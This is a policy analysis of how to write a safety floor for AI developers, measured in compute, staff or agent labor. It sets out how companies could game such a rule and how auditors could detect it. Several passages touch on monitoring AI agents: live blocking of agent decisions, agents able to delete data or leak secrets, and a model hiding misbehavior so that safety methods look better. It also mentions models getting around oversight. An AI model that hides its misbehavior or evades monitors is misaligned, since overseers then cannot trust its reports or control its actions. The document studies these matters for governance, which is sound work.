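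Agents also do safety research, sometimes with very little compute. In a demonstration Anthropic published in April 2026, nine agents worked on a safety problem for 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap on the task, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. The agents' compute should count as safety work and appear in the base once. The project also supports Anthropic's caution, reported by IT之家, that compute share does not measure total safety effort because safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models.

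### Whether monitoring counts as safety work

Monitoring makes agents safer, but counting it as safety work could let a developer meet a floor without doing any more research. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of internal runs and estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The company requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give its stronger models tools, and for all use of Astra with tools. The percentage varies substantially between workloads. A spokesperson said the estimate reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

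If monitoring counts as safety work under a 10% floor, the example developer gets closer to compliance by running more agents. Its monitor uses 11 units of compute, which is 20% of the 55 units used by the agents it watches. At that ratio, each additional unit of agent compute adds 0.2 units of monitoring. The base grows by 1.2 units, so the requirement rises by 0.12, but reported safety work rises by 0.2.

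Let *M* be the compute used by these agents. The rest of the base is 534 units, including the 30 units of safety research. The developer meets the floor when

30 + 0.2*M* ≥ 0.1 × (534 + 1.2*M*),

which means when *M* reaches about 293 units. If its agents' compute doubled every month, the developer would get there from 55 units in about two and a half months without adding any safety research. The same thing can happen under any floor below 16.7%, which is monitoring's share of the agents and monitoring combined (0.2/1.2).

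Companies have strong reasons to monitor agents anyway, since an agent with access to company systems can delete data or leak secrets. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August and that its live monitoring blocked about 0.002% of them. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers.

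A safety floor should probably exempt the running of monitors, counting it neither in the base nor as safety work. Leaving it in the base would slightly discourage monitoring, just as leaving in the filtering of training data would discourage filtering. Research into better monitors should still count as safety research. Anthropic already makes a similar distinction in a risk report from early 2026, which has separate headings for several kinds of monitoring and for "Active AI safety R&D on models". Dean and Larsen also keep the two apart in their sample disclosure, where misuse classifiers and non-capabilities research each use 4% of compute. Adding them together would double the apparent safety share.

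### How developers can disguise internal use

If the base includes only research use, a developer can shrink it by recording research agents as product testing. Relabelling the 40-unit research agent would reduce the example developer's base from 560 units to 520 and its requirement from 56 to 52. The jobs the agent starts would reveal the relabelling, because product testing rarely involves launching hundreds of training experiments. Dean and Larsen propose that the record of each internal inference job link to the R&D jobs it launched. An auditor could also check whether the agent's code ended up in the product or in the training software. Counting all internal use removes the incentive to relabel, since product testing would be in the base too.

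A developer can get around even that definition by running its agents through an ordinary customer account. Internal use can also be mistaken for customer use in cases where nobody seems to have been hiding anything. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, ran 100 copies of the company's coding agent for 30 days to work on his software project, OpenClaw. The API bill was $1.3 million, which OpenAI covered as a research investment, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. His agents could look like a large customer in a log sorted by account type, but the payment records would show that OpenAI paid the bill.

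The drafter should therefore classify use by who directs the work and who pays for it. An account should be examined more closely if it receives credits, refunds or unusually low prices, or if its agents have access to the developer's private code. Transcripts would be the most direct evidence, but Dean and Larsen's proposed log omits them for accounts with zero data retention, where the developer does not keep customers' conversations. The rule should bar a developer from using such accounts for its own work.

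A developer could also hide internal use among free users, because serving them brings in no revenue that an auditor could compare with the compute. Suppose the example developer reports its 120 units of internal use and 80 units of free customer service as a single line called "unpaid use". If the rule excludes the whole line as customer inference, the base falls from 600 units to 480 and the requirement from 60 to 48. Reporting the two separately would prevent this, and auditors can use traffic patterns to help check the split. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* explains that a person typing into a chat window makes a fairly predictable number of requests, while a fleet of agents makes orders of magnitude more. If a few accounts labeled as free users have continuous traffic and access to internal systems, they are unlikely to belong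 to members of the public.

A developer can also present monitoring it would have paid for anyway as new safety research. An auditor can detect this by checking the developer's older budgets and who receives the alerts. If the security team was paying for a monitor before the floor took effect, moving its cost to the safety team adds no safety work. Dean and Larsen propose that each monitoring record identify the workloads the monitor watches, which would also help an auditor distinguish a monitor in daily operation from an experiment on a new one.

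### Internal use in current law

California's SB 53, as quoted in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, requires a large frontier developer to describe how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The law defines frontier models by their training compute, so it can cover a model that the developer never releases.

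SB 53 also requires these developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of this risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But a developer can meet both duties by describing risks and controls, without stating how much compute its internal models use. New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's law closely, so New York filings are unlikely to include that figure either.

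The White House accord sets no share of compute for any purpose, so federal policy offers no obvious substitute. Dean and Larsen recommend that developers first include compute disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, perhaps updating the figures every two weeks. They want the disclosures to move as soon as possible to financial filings or a dedicated regulation, where developers would face real liability for false figures.

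## Using research staff and agents as the base

A compute floor gives safety researchers chips, but it doesn't require a developer to employ enough people to use them well. A drafter who thinks safety work is limited more by a shortage of skilled labor than by a shortage of chips could set the floor on labor, for example by requiring 10% of research staff to do safety work. Some safety research needs little compute but a lot of judgment about which dangers to test for and whether to believe the results. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may speed up safety research less than capability research, because progress on safety is harder to measure. For instance, a safety method can look more successful than it is if a model hides its misbehavior.

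Staff are also easier to count than chip-hours. According to Chan and colleagues, human resources departments already record staff by role and salary, and outsiders can estimate headcount from public sources such as LinkedIn. A labor base tends to grow more slowly than a compute base, because it grows only as fast as the developer hires.

The example developer employs 1,000 people in research, and 60 of them (6%) do safety work. A 10% floor would require 100 people to do so.

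### People, full-time equivalents, hours and payroll

The OECD's Frascati Manual, the international guide to R&D statistics, has two ways of counting research personnel. Headcount is the number of individuals who contribute to R&D during a period. Full-time equivalents (FTEs) are the hours people actually spend on R&D divided by the hours they would normally work in that period, usually a year. Someone who spends 30% of a normal year on R&D is one person but 0.3 FTE, and nobody can count as more than one FTE. A safety floor needs this calculation for both all research and safety research.

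The choice matters most when people split their time. Suppose another 80 of the example developer's researchers each spend a tenth of their time on safety. Suppose the 60 full-time safety researchers work 50 hours a week and cost $300,000 a year each, while everyone else works 40 hours and costs $500,000.

| Measure | Safety work | Base | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who do any safety work | 140 | 1,000 | 14% |
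| People whose main team does safety work | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Full-time equivalents | 68 | 1,000 | 6.8% |
| Weekly hours | 3,320 | 40,600 | 8.2% |
| Annual payroll | $22 million | $488 million | 4.5% |

The developer meets a 10% floor only if the rule counts everyone who does any safety work, and it fails a 5% floor only if the rule uses payroll. FTEs seem the best of these measures. They count part-time work in proportion to the time spent, and unlike raw hours, they don't increase when a team works or reports longer weeks. Payroll reflects seniority, but also how well people negotiated. It usually includes stock, as in Epoch AI's breakdown of AI companies' spending, so the safety percentage can depend on how each company values its stock.

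The rule must also define research staff. Chan and colleagues recommend counting AI researchers by team and seniority. They exclude people who build products, features or services on top of existing AI systems, and business, operational, marketing and legal staff. The Frascati Manual defines R&D personnel more broadly, including technicians, managers and clerical staff who directly support research, but not canteen or security staff. OpenAI uses "researcher" more broadly still, for any member of its research organization, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

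If 250 of the example developer's 1,000 people build infrastructure or manage projects, and none of them works on safety, leaving them out of the base raises the safety share from 6% to 8%. It is unclear whether engineers who maintain research infrastructure are "operational" staff under Chan and colleagues' definition. A floor should probably include these engineers in the base, since experiments can't run without them, and should probably count those who support safety teams as safety staff.

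### What developers disclose about safety staff

Very little public data exists on what share of research staff work on safety. The best recent attempt to collect it is a company survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the nonprofit published in July. The survey asked companies for the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers on teams that focus primarily on technical safety research, with each person counted once under their main team.

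Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai gave the size of its safety team, "10+". Z.ai described the team's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and building safety classifiers, so a floor restricted to safety research might count few of the team's members. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no sizes, and the published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which did not return the survey.

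The survey therefore gives no safety share for any of these developers. It did not collect figures for total research staff, and ten people would be 10% of a staff of 100 but 2% of a staff of 500. Even with the total, Z.ai's answer would give only a minimum share.

Other published figures are poor substitutes. Anthropic's 6% estimate for safety's share of research compute doesn't show how many people shared that compute, and Epoch AI's figure for the company's staff costs includes other expenses. But the records exist. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed staffing data during its 11-week assessment of Anthropic.

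### How a developer can raise its staff share

The easiest way to raise the share is to change job titles. An engineer who tests models during training can become a "safety evaluation engineer" while doing the same work. The example developer would need to retitle 40 people to meet a 10% floor. An auditor could compare each new safety researcher's projects with their projects a year earlier, and should be suspicious if only the title has changed.

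Measuring staff in FTEs stops a developer from counting part-time assignments as whole people, but many small fractions can still inflate the total. If each of the 940 other researchers claims to spend 5% of the week on safety, perhaps by attending a weekly safety meeting, that adds 47 FTEs and brings the total to 107. A rule could prevent this by excluding anyone who spends less than a quarter of their time on safety. This would also exclude some real work, but an auditor would have far fewer claims to check. Chan and colleagues propose software that classifies what researchers do on their screens, which would give better evidence than managers' estimates. They acknowledge that it would miss time people spend thinking away from their computers and would raise privacy concerns.

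Contractors can inflate the safety share whether or not the rule counts them. Suppose the example developer hires 200 workers through a data-labelling firm to grade its models' answers to dangerous requests. If the rule counts them all as safety staff, the share rises to 260 of 1,200, or 21.7%. If the rule counts only employees, the developer could move 400 capability researchers to a staffing agency, which would raise the share to 60 of 600, or 10%.

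The Frascati Manual counts outside workers who are an integral part of a company's own R&D, but not the staff of a firm that sells the company a finished service. Under that rule, the 400 agency researchers would stay in the base. If the labellers' firm only delivered batches of graded answers, the labellers would count on neither side of the ratio. If the labellers worked inside the developer's teams, a drafter could still leave them out by counting only people who design research or build the systems for it.

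Junior hires are a harder problem, because they may do useful work. To reach 10% by hiring alone, the developer needs 45 more safety researchers, since each hire also enlarges the base. At $150,000 each, 45 junior researchers cost $6.75 million a year, compared with $22.5 million for the same number at $500,000. A payroll floor removes the advantage of hiring junior staff, but it lets the developer raise its share with a few very expensive hires. With the payroll in the table above, hiring one safety researcher for $20 million would raise the share from 4.5% to 8.3%. A better rule would count FTEs and require the safety teams to have roughly the same mix of seniority as other research teams.

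A developer can also shrink the base by moving research groups into a product division. A single reorganization that moved 400 people would be enough to meet the 10% floor. Chan and colleagues' exclusion of product staff covers people who build on top of existing AI systems, which describes an engineer designing a chat window but not a team training the next coding model. The exclusion would be easy to abuse if it followed the organization chart instead. As with compute, a drafter can ask whether people's work changes a model's weights or tests possible changes to them. Moving a research group to an affiliate could shrink the base in the same way.

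### Adding agents to the count

Even an accurate staff count becomes less meaningful as agents take over research tasks. Suppose the example developer lays off half of its 940 other researchers and replaces them with agents. Its 60 safety researchers are now 11.3% of a staff of 530, so it meets a 10% floor that it used to fail, although it does no more safety research and may do as much capability research as before. If the developer instead keeps all 1,000 people and agents double its research output, the floor still requires 100 safety researchers.

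The obvious remedy is to count agents as labor. One way is to count agent-workdays, as OpenAI does when it reports 3.1 of them for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and that the count includes parallel runs and subagents started by other agents. The ratio amounts to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, but it doesn't mean that the agents did three days of human work.

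Suppose the example developer has 3,000 agents running around the clock, which equals 9,000 agents working eight-hour days. That is nine for each person, about three times OpenAI's ratio in August. A developer could plausibly reach that ratio soon, because until June OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. If 180 of the 9,000 agent equivalents do safety work, the share of the developer's research labor that goes to safety depends on how much each one counts relative to a person.

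| Weight of an agent | Safety labor | All research labor | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| A tenth of a person | 60 + 18 = 78 | 1,000 + 900 = 1,900 | 4.1% |
| A whole person | 60 + 180 = 240 | 1,000 + 9,000 = 10,000 | 2.4% |

If each agent equivalent counts as *w* people, the share is

(60 + 180*w*) / (1,000 + 9,000*w*).

A 5% floor is met if agents count for nothing (*w* = 0) and missed once each agent counts for more than about one twenty-seventh of a person (*w* > 0.037). No measurement of agents' productivity is precise enough to distinguish a thirtieth of a researcher from a twentieth, so compliance would depend on an almost arbitrary choice of conversion rate.

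### Units for agent labor

Counting copies of agents is the simplest method, but it produces the count that is easiest to inflate. A developer can split one safety project among 50 subagents, or start agents that do almost nothing. Monitoring makes the problem worse. If the example developer gave each of its 9,000 agent equivalents its own small monitor and counted the monitors as safety workers, its safety share would rise to 48.6%.

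Counting running hours at least requires an agent to be running, but it gives slower agents more credit. An agent that takes eight hours to finish a task counts for eight times as much as one that finishes it in an hour. A developer could therefore run its safety agents on its slowest chips and report more safety labor for the same work. It could also count the time agents spend waiting for experiments to finish, unless the rule excluded it.

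Measuring agent labor in tokens gives more weight to longer answers, so a developer could inflate the safety share by instructing safety agents to reason at length and capability agents to be brief. Token counts are also a poor measure of importance. A decision about which experiment to run uses few tokens but can determine how a team spends a month.

Pricing the tokens makes usage of different models easier to add together, but the developer sets its own token prices, and converting the money into people gives strange results. A researcher who costs $500,000 a year costs about $2,000 per working day. At that rate, the tokens used by OpenAI's median researcher in August, worth more than $600 a day, would count as about 0.3 additional people. A 90th-percentile user's $7,000 a day would count as 3.5. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some now use up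 to $23,000 a day, or 11.5 people. Fortune (2026) describes a few OpenAI users as comfortable running many agents while most use them sparingly, so reassigning a few heavy users to safety could change the share more than hiring a whole team.

Compute is harder to inflate, because each wasted chip-hour is one the developer could have used or sold. But a floor that measures agents by their compute is a compute floor. The other methods also indirectly become compute floors when agents greatly outnumber people. If the example developer had 90,000 agent equivalents, each counted as a whole person, and 2% of them still did safety work, its safety share would be 2.04%. The 1,000 people would barely affect the result, and an auditor would essentially be measuring how the developer divides its agents' running time. That is the same as the division of their compute if all the agents use similar models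 and hardware, but if they don't, chip-hours are the more accurate measure.

Valuing tasks by how long a person would have taken comes closest to measuring labor. OpenAI already groups agents' tasks this way when it calculates success rates. But someone has to estimate the human time, and a developer could use generous estimates for safety tasks. The rule would also have to specify how to count failed tasks. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own. At that rate, agents that attempt 100 three-hour tasks would attempt 300 hours of human work but complete only 138 hours of it without help.

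Even completed tasks may be worth less than the time estimate suggests. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued that AI could write 90% of a company's code while making its engineers less than twice as productive, because it lets people produce very low-value code with little effort. A commenter on the blog objected more generally to measuring the fraction of work AI does, since having AI changes what work a company chooses to do. For example, an agent might produce 200 charts for a safety report that no person would have spent weeks drawing, and it would be a mistake to count those weeks as safety labor.

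### How much research still needs people

People and agents also work on the same tasks, so any agent count has to divide the credit, and the result depends heavily on how. Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* describes a Google DeepMind report which found that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Agents did more than half of this work if credit goes to whoever wrote the code, but about 12% if they get credit only for changes that no person steered or contributed to. Anthropic's 26% figure for Claude uses a third test, whether the model "leads" the work.

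The 88% figure is good evidence that people remained involved, but not good evidence of how much work they did. Steering a change could mean writing one sentence or spending a day on the design. Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress, and attributed an unusually strong new model to more compute and organizational investment.

A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps researchers build its successors, as a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026) adds that agents at the lab now choose and run some experiments for the next Gemini model with their own share of compute, though the lab has not disclosed the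 size of that share. These accounts don't necessarily contradict the October report, since AI could contribute a lot to research without making it faster overall. But the October report is the better guide to how much people still do, because it measured human involvement, while Kavukcuoglu's remarks are a general description.

OpenAI's evidence also shows agents working under human direction. In the six months before its September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results. Performance also varies by task. Udinmwen reports success on 79% of checks on training runs but failure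 on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems.

Outside tests had similar results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked frontier models to discover a new training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human researchers' improvement. This is only one comparison, and it is with a published result, while most research projects don't find anything good enough to publish. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees.

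On balance, people were still directing most AI research in late 2026, even where agents did most of the typing. That may not last, since OpenAI's success rates rose through July and METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. However, Lorica notes that METR's estimates of the current speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. A drafter should therefore avoid writing a fixed conversion rate between agents and people into a rule, because the right rate could change within months.

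### A separate floor for people

The best reason to keep a floor for people is that someone has to be able to tell when the agents are wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could produce more work to review while giving companies a reason to employ fewer researchers. People who no longer write the code or run the experiments could also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. The paper says policymakers may have to consider minimum levels of human involvement in AI research. A developer that could meet its whole obligation with agents might have nobody left who understood its safety research well enough to question it.

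But a percentage of staff gives little protection if the staff is shrinking. After the example developer replaces 470 people with agents, a 10% floor requires only 53 safety researchers, fewer than it has now. A drafter could also link the floor to agents, for example by requiring safety staff to equal 10% of research staff or one person per 100 agent equivalents, whichever is higher. With 9,000 agent equivalents, the developer would need 90 people. The ratio of one to 100 is arbitrary, and a developer could lower the requirement by underreporting agents' running time. Still, the required number of people would rise with the amount of work they have to oversee.

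The main objection to a human floor is that people without compute can't do the work. OpenAI's Superalignment team had well-known researchers and still struggled to get chips. Chan and colleagues cite researchers who argue that compute and cognitive labor are complements in frontier experiments, meaning that adding one helps less without the other. As a rough estimate from Tadepalli's formula for software progress, which gives labor slightly more weight than compute, a team with 10% of the labor but only 1% of the compute would make about 3.5% as much progress as the whole company could. That is less than a team with 5% of each would make. The formula describes AI research in general, and some safety work needs much less compute, so the loss of progress may be smaller in practice.

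Two floors would answer both concerns, one for staff, measured in FTEs, and one for compute. Agents would then count only through the compute they use, so nobody would have to decide how many agents equal one person. But the two percentages should be chosen together. Suppose the example developer meets a 10% staff floor by moving 40 capability researchers to safety, but its compute floor is only 5% of the 600-unit base. Its 100 safety researchers would share 30 units, or 0.3 units each, down from 0.5 before the move. Everyone else would have 0.63 units each. Raising the compute floor to 10% would give both groups 0.6 units per person.

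## Deciding which companies and whose compute count

A developer can shrink its base by moving part of its work to another company. If a 10% floor counts only the developer's own compute, the example developer can have an affiliate run 300 of its 370 units of experiments and send back all the results. Its base then falls from 600 units to 300, and its requirement falls from 60 units to 30. Its existing 30 units of safety research now meet the floor, although the two companies together do the same research as before.

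The plan fails if the rule also treats the affiliate as a developer, because the affiliate would then owe 30 units on its own 300 and have none. But a rule that copies its scope from existing law could miss the affiliate. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or started training one, and an affiliate that runs only small experiments has done neither. Companies also set up affiliates for ordinary reasons, such as tax or hiring abroad, so an auditor can't treat a new one as proof of evasion.

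### Who owns the chips, directs the work and gets the results

A rule can assign compute to the company that owns the chips, the company that directs the work or the company that gets the results. These are all the same company if a developer does everything itself, but few leading developers work that way. The table shows which company's base would include the compute under each rule.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips? | Who directs the work? | Who gets the results? |
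|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft, and OpenAI until April 2026 |
| Amazon and Google sell access to Claude on their clouds | Amazon or Google | Amazon or Google | The cloud company and Anthropic |
| Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX | SpaceX | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use their parents' chips | The parent | The lab | The lab and the parent's other businesses |

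Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models and runs them in its own data centers, both for products such as Copilot and for customers of its Azure cloud. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending, $6.8 billion including customer inference, presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running the models. Epoch AI thought this spending was significant but possibly less than the $1.8 billion OpenAI spent on its own inference. If Microsoft had also spent $1.8 billion, including it would have raised a 5% floor on all compute from $340 million to $430 million.

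The gap was similar a year later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including Microsoft's inference might add about 25%, and at most 50%, to OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers it debatable whether this compute is OpenAI's, since OpenAI shared in the revenue but had no operational control.

The revenue part of that argument is now out of date. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that it would no longer pay OpenAI a revenue share, while OpenAI would keep paying one to Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that the discontinued payments were for OpenAI products that Microsoft resells on its cloud. A rule that assigned compute by revenue would have removed this compute from OpenAI's base in April, even though the same chips kept running the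 same models. Assigning it to Microsoft because Microsoft directs the work does not depend on the payment terms.

For Claude, Epoch AI estimates that inference on other companies' clouds would also add roughly 25% to Anthropic's total. If cloud partners served the example developer's models on that scale, they would use 250 units. Counting those units toward the developer's total would raise a 5% floor on all compute from 50 units of safety research to 62.5. If the rule left them out, the developer could lower the requirement to 30 units by moving its own 400 units of customer inference to a partner. A drafter who chooses total compute because wide use of a model creates risk should therefore count the partner's inference toward the developer's total. A research base excludes running finished models for customers, whether the developer or a partner does it.

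SpaceX competes with Anthropic and also supplies it with compute. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's share-offering filing, which describes agreements from May 2026 giving Anthropic capacity at two data center sites, Colossus and Colossus II. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a cheaper initial period, and either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus II at the time. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the arrangement still appeared in Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November.

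Ownership is a poor test of whose compute counts when one company rents chips from another. Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's first Colossus site, which Epoch AI estimates has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, out of about 550,000 at both sites at the end of 2025. An ownership test would require SpaceX, rather than Anthropic, to do safety research in proportion to Anthropic's experiments, which SpaceX doesn't direct and may know nothing about. If chip-hours instead count toward the company that uses them, they are part of Anthropic's base until the rental ends and part of SpaceX's once SpaceX starts using the chips.

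An ownership test would also make a developer's base depend on how it finances its hardware. Anthropic rents nearly all its chips today, but Forlini reports that the company plans to set up its own data centers. Its base would then grow as it moved jobs from rented chips to its own, even if it ran no more jobs in total.

### Labs inside large companies

Google and Meta own the chips their AI labs use, but they also use chips for much else. Epoch AI estimates that Google was operating the equivalent of around 4 million H100s at the end of 2025. Its median estimate for Google DeepMind is about 1.6 million, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips. A 5% floor would require about 79,000 H100 equivalents for safety research if it covered only Google DeepMind, but about 200,000, or an eighth of the lab's compute, if it covered everything Google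 owns. Google's total also includes chips it rents to Anthropic, so the amount Google had to set aside for safety research would depend partly on compute Anthropic uses for Claude.

Counting only the lab's compute leaves out too much, because other divisions also run the lab's models. Google allocates about half its machine-learning compute to its cloud division, whose work includes running Gemini for business customers. A total-compute floor that excluded the cloud division would leave out much of Google's own customer inference.

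It is better to define the compute by the kind of model, regardless of which division uses it. SB 53 covers foundation models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A floor that counted only work on such models would leave out the systems that choose advertisements and Instagram videos. A definition based on technical design would include them, because Epoch AI notes that Instagram's recommendation systems are also large transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Some experiments will improve both kinds of system, and the safer default is to count those in full unless the company can show how the work divides.

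The chips a parent company owns are not even a reliable upper limit. Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s at the end of 2025 and had also signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI expects Meta to use much more compute than it owns as those deals take effect.

### Ownership, control, accounts and benefit

If the rule assigns compute to whoever directs the work, the example developer's affiliate could still fall outside the base, because its own managers could formally direct the experiments. The rule therefore also has to specify which companies to treat as one.

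California's SB 53 and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", whether directly or through intermediaries. But they use the term only to decide whether a developer is large, meaning that it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The duties fall on the developer alone. A floor that copied these laws would count affiliates' revenue but not their compute, so the drafter would have to add that the base includes affiliates' compute.

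Neither law defines control. A company that holds most of the votes in another clearly controls it, but Anthropic is a harder case. According to Anthropic's filing, one class of shares gives a company organized by the founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no economic rights. A trust with no financial interest elects most of the directors. Strategic business partners mainly hold nonvoting shares. The founders' company and the trust could each reasonably be said to control Anthropic, while a partner could own a large part of its value without controlling it.

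An ownership threshold avoids arguments about control but can include too much or too little. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12%. A 10% threshold could make Amazon an affiliate and add Amazon's AI research to Anthropic's base, although Anthropic has no say in that research. A 50% threshold would leave Amazon out, but it would also let the example developer exclude its affiliate by keeping a 49% stake and selling the rest to a friendly investor. Ownership thresholds also miss influence through contracts. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets.

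New York will collect some ownership data, but it is of limited use for a floor. Under the RAISE Act, a privately held large developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded one must name only owners of 50% or more. If Anthropic were publicly traded, it would not have to name Amazon. The disclosure also leaves out what the developer owns, which a regulator needs to know to find compute in affiliates.

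A drafter could instead rely on consolidated accounts, in which a parent company combines its own finances with those of the companies it controls. Auditors have already examined which companies belong in these accounts, and sales between those companies cancel out. But a venture that two companies own equally often isn't included line by line in either company's accounts. The accounts also don't record chip-hours, so the regulator could use the list of companies but would still need compute records from each one.

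The benefit test counts work toward the base of whoever receives the results. It would bring the 300 units back into the example developer's base even after the developer sold most of the affiliate, because the developer would still receive the results. But nearly every AI company benefits from published research, and Microsoft benefits from OpenAI's training runs as both a licensee and a shareholder. The test is workable only if it is limited to results that a company orders or receives before the public does.

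Tests based on control and benefit work well together. The base would include all foundation-model work by the developer and companies under common control with it, which the US research tax credit also groups together. It would also include work the developer commissions from others. The same grouping should apply to staff, or the developer could move researchers to an affiliate along with the experiments.

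### Compute counted twice or not at all

When two companies share hardware, the same chip-hour counts for both under some wordings and for neither under others. Suppose the example developer rents 300 of its 1,000 units from a partner that develops its own models. The partner's chips provide 800 units and it uses the other 500 itself, so the two companies together use 1,500 units.

| The rule counts compute on chips that a company | Developer's base | Partner's base | Sum |
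|---|---|---|---|
| Owns | 700 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Uses | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Owns or uses | 1,000 | 800 | 1,800 |
| Owns and uses | 700 | 500 | 1,200 |

A 10% floor would require 180 units of safety research from the two companies under "owns or uses" but only 120 under "owns and uses". A drafter might choose the first wording to be thorough, or a lawyer might suggest the second to avoid double counting. Two regulators can create the same errors even with well-drafted rules, if one country assigns rented chips to the owner and another assigns them to the user.

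Contracts for future capacity also complicate the count. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined total of at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. If a developer paid for chips it didn't need and the cloud company let another customer use them, a rule based on payment would count that compute as the developer's, while a rule based on use would count it as the other customer's.

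Safety research can also count twice. If the rule covered the example developer and its affiliate separately, each would owe 30 units on a base of 300. They could fund a single 30-unit project and both report all of it. The same boundary should therefore apply to the base and to safety research, with each chip-hour counted for only one company.

Public filings don't help much in finding these errors. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted 18 relationships, treating an investment and a supply contract with the same company as two. Both sides disclosed the relationship by name in only four cases. Only Anthropic named the other party in eight, only the partner did in four, and neither did in two. One partner, Akamai, disclosed a commitment from Anthropic of about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai.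 Companies don't have to name every supplier in these financial disclosures, so a regulator that relied on Anthropic's prospectus alone would miss some of its suppliers.

### Prices between related companies

If the floor is a share of spending, a group can meet it by changing the prices its companies charge each other. Suppose each unit of the example developer's compute costs $1 million, so it spends $30 million of its $600 million research budget on safety. It then moves the safety research to an affiliate and pays the affiliate $63.3 million for the same 30 units. Safety spending is now 10% of a budget of $633.3 million. The extra $33.3 million is profit for the affiliate, so the group loses nothing.

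The developer could also buy its experiments from an affiliate at an artificially low price. To reach 10% this way, it would have to pay $70 million for experiments that cost $370 million, which an auditor would easily notice. Overpaying for safety research would require a much smaller price distortion, and outsiders have few market prices to compare it with. Counting chip-hours prevents both tricks, because the price paid doesn't change the number of chip-hours used.

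Health insurance provides the closest evidence that companies do this. US insurers must spend at least 80% of premiums on care and quality improvement in plans for individuals and small employers, and at least 85% in plans for large employers. Insurers that fall short refund the difference to customers. A similar 85% minimum applies to private insurers that run plans for Medicare, the federal program for older people. Payments to a clinic or pharmacy count as care even if the insurer's parent company owns it, and the rule doesn't limit the profit it makes. A group that owns both an insurer and a pharmacy can therefore pay the pharmacy more, report higher spending on care and keep the money.

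Frank and Milhaupt described this problem in 2022 in Brookings' *Profits, medical loss ratios, and the ownership structure of Medicare Advantage plans*. They found that related businesses could account for about 20% to 71% of a health plan's spending. The top figure was for Kaiser, whose Medicare plans reported a loss of $24.6 million in 2019 while its hospitals made a gross profit of $3.73 billion. The 71% is doubtful because it assumes $43.3 billion in payments to Kaiser companies, which is more than the $39.6 billion the same analysis gives for all of the health plan's contractual payments. Frank and Milhaupt showed that insurers had the opportunity to shift profits, but said the extent of the practice was "yet unknown".

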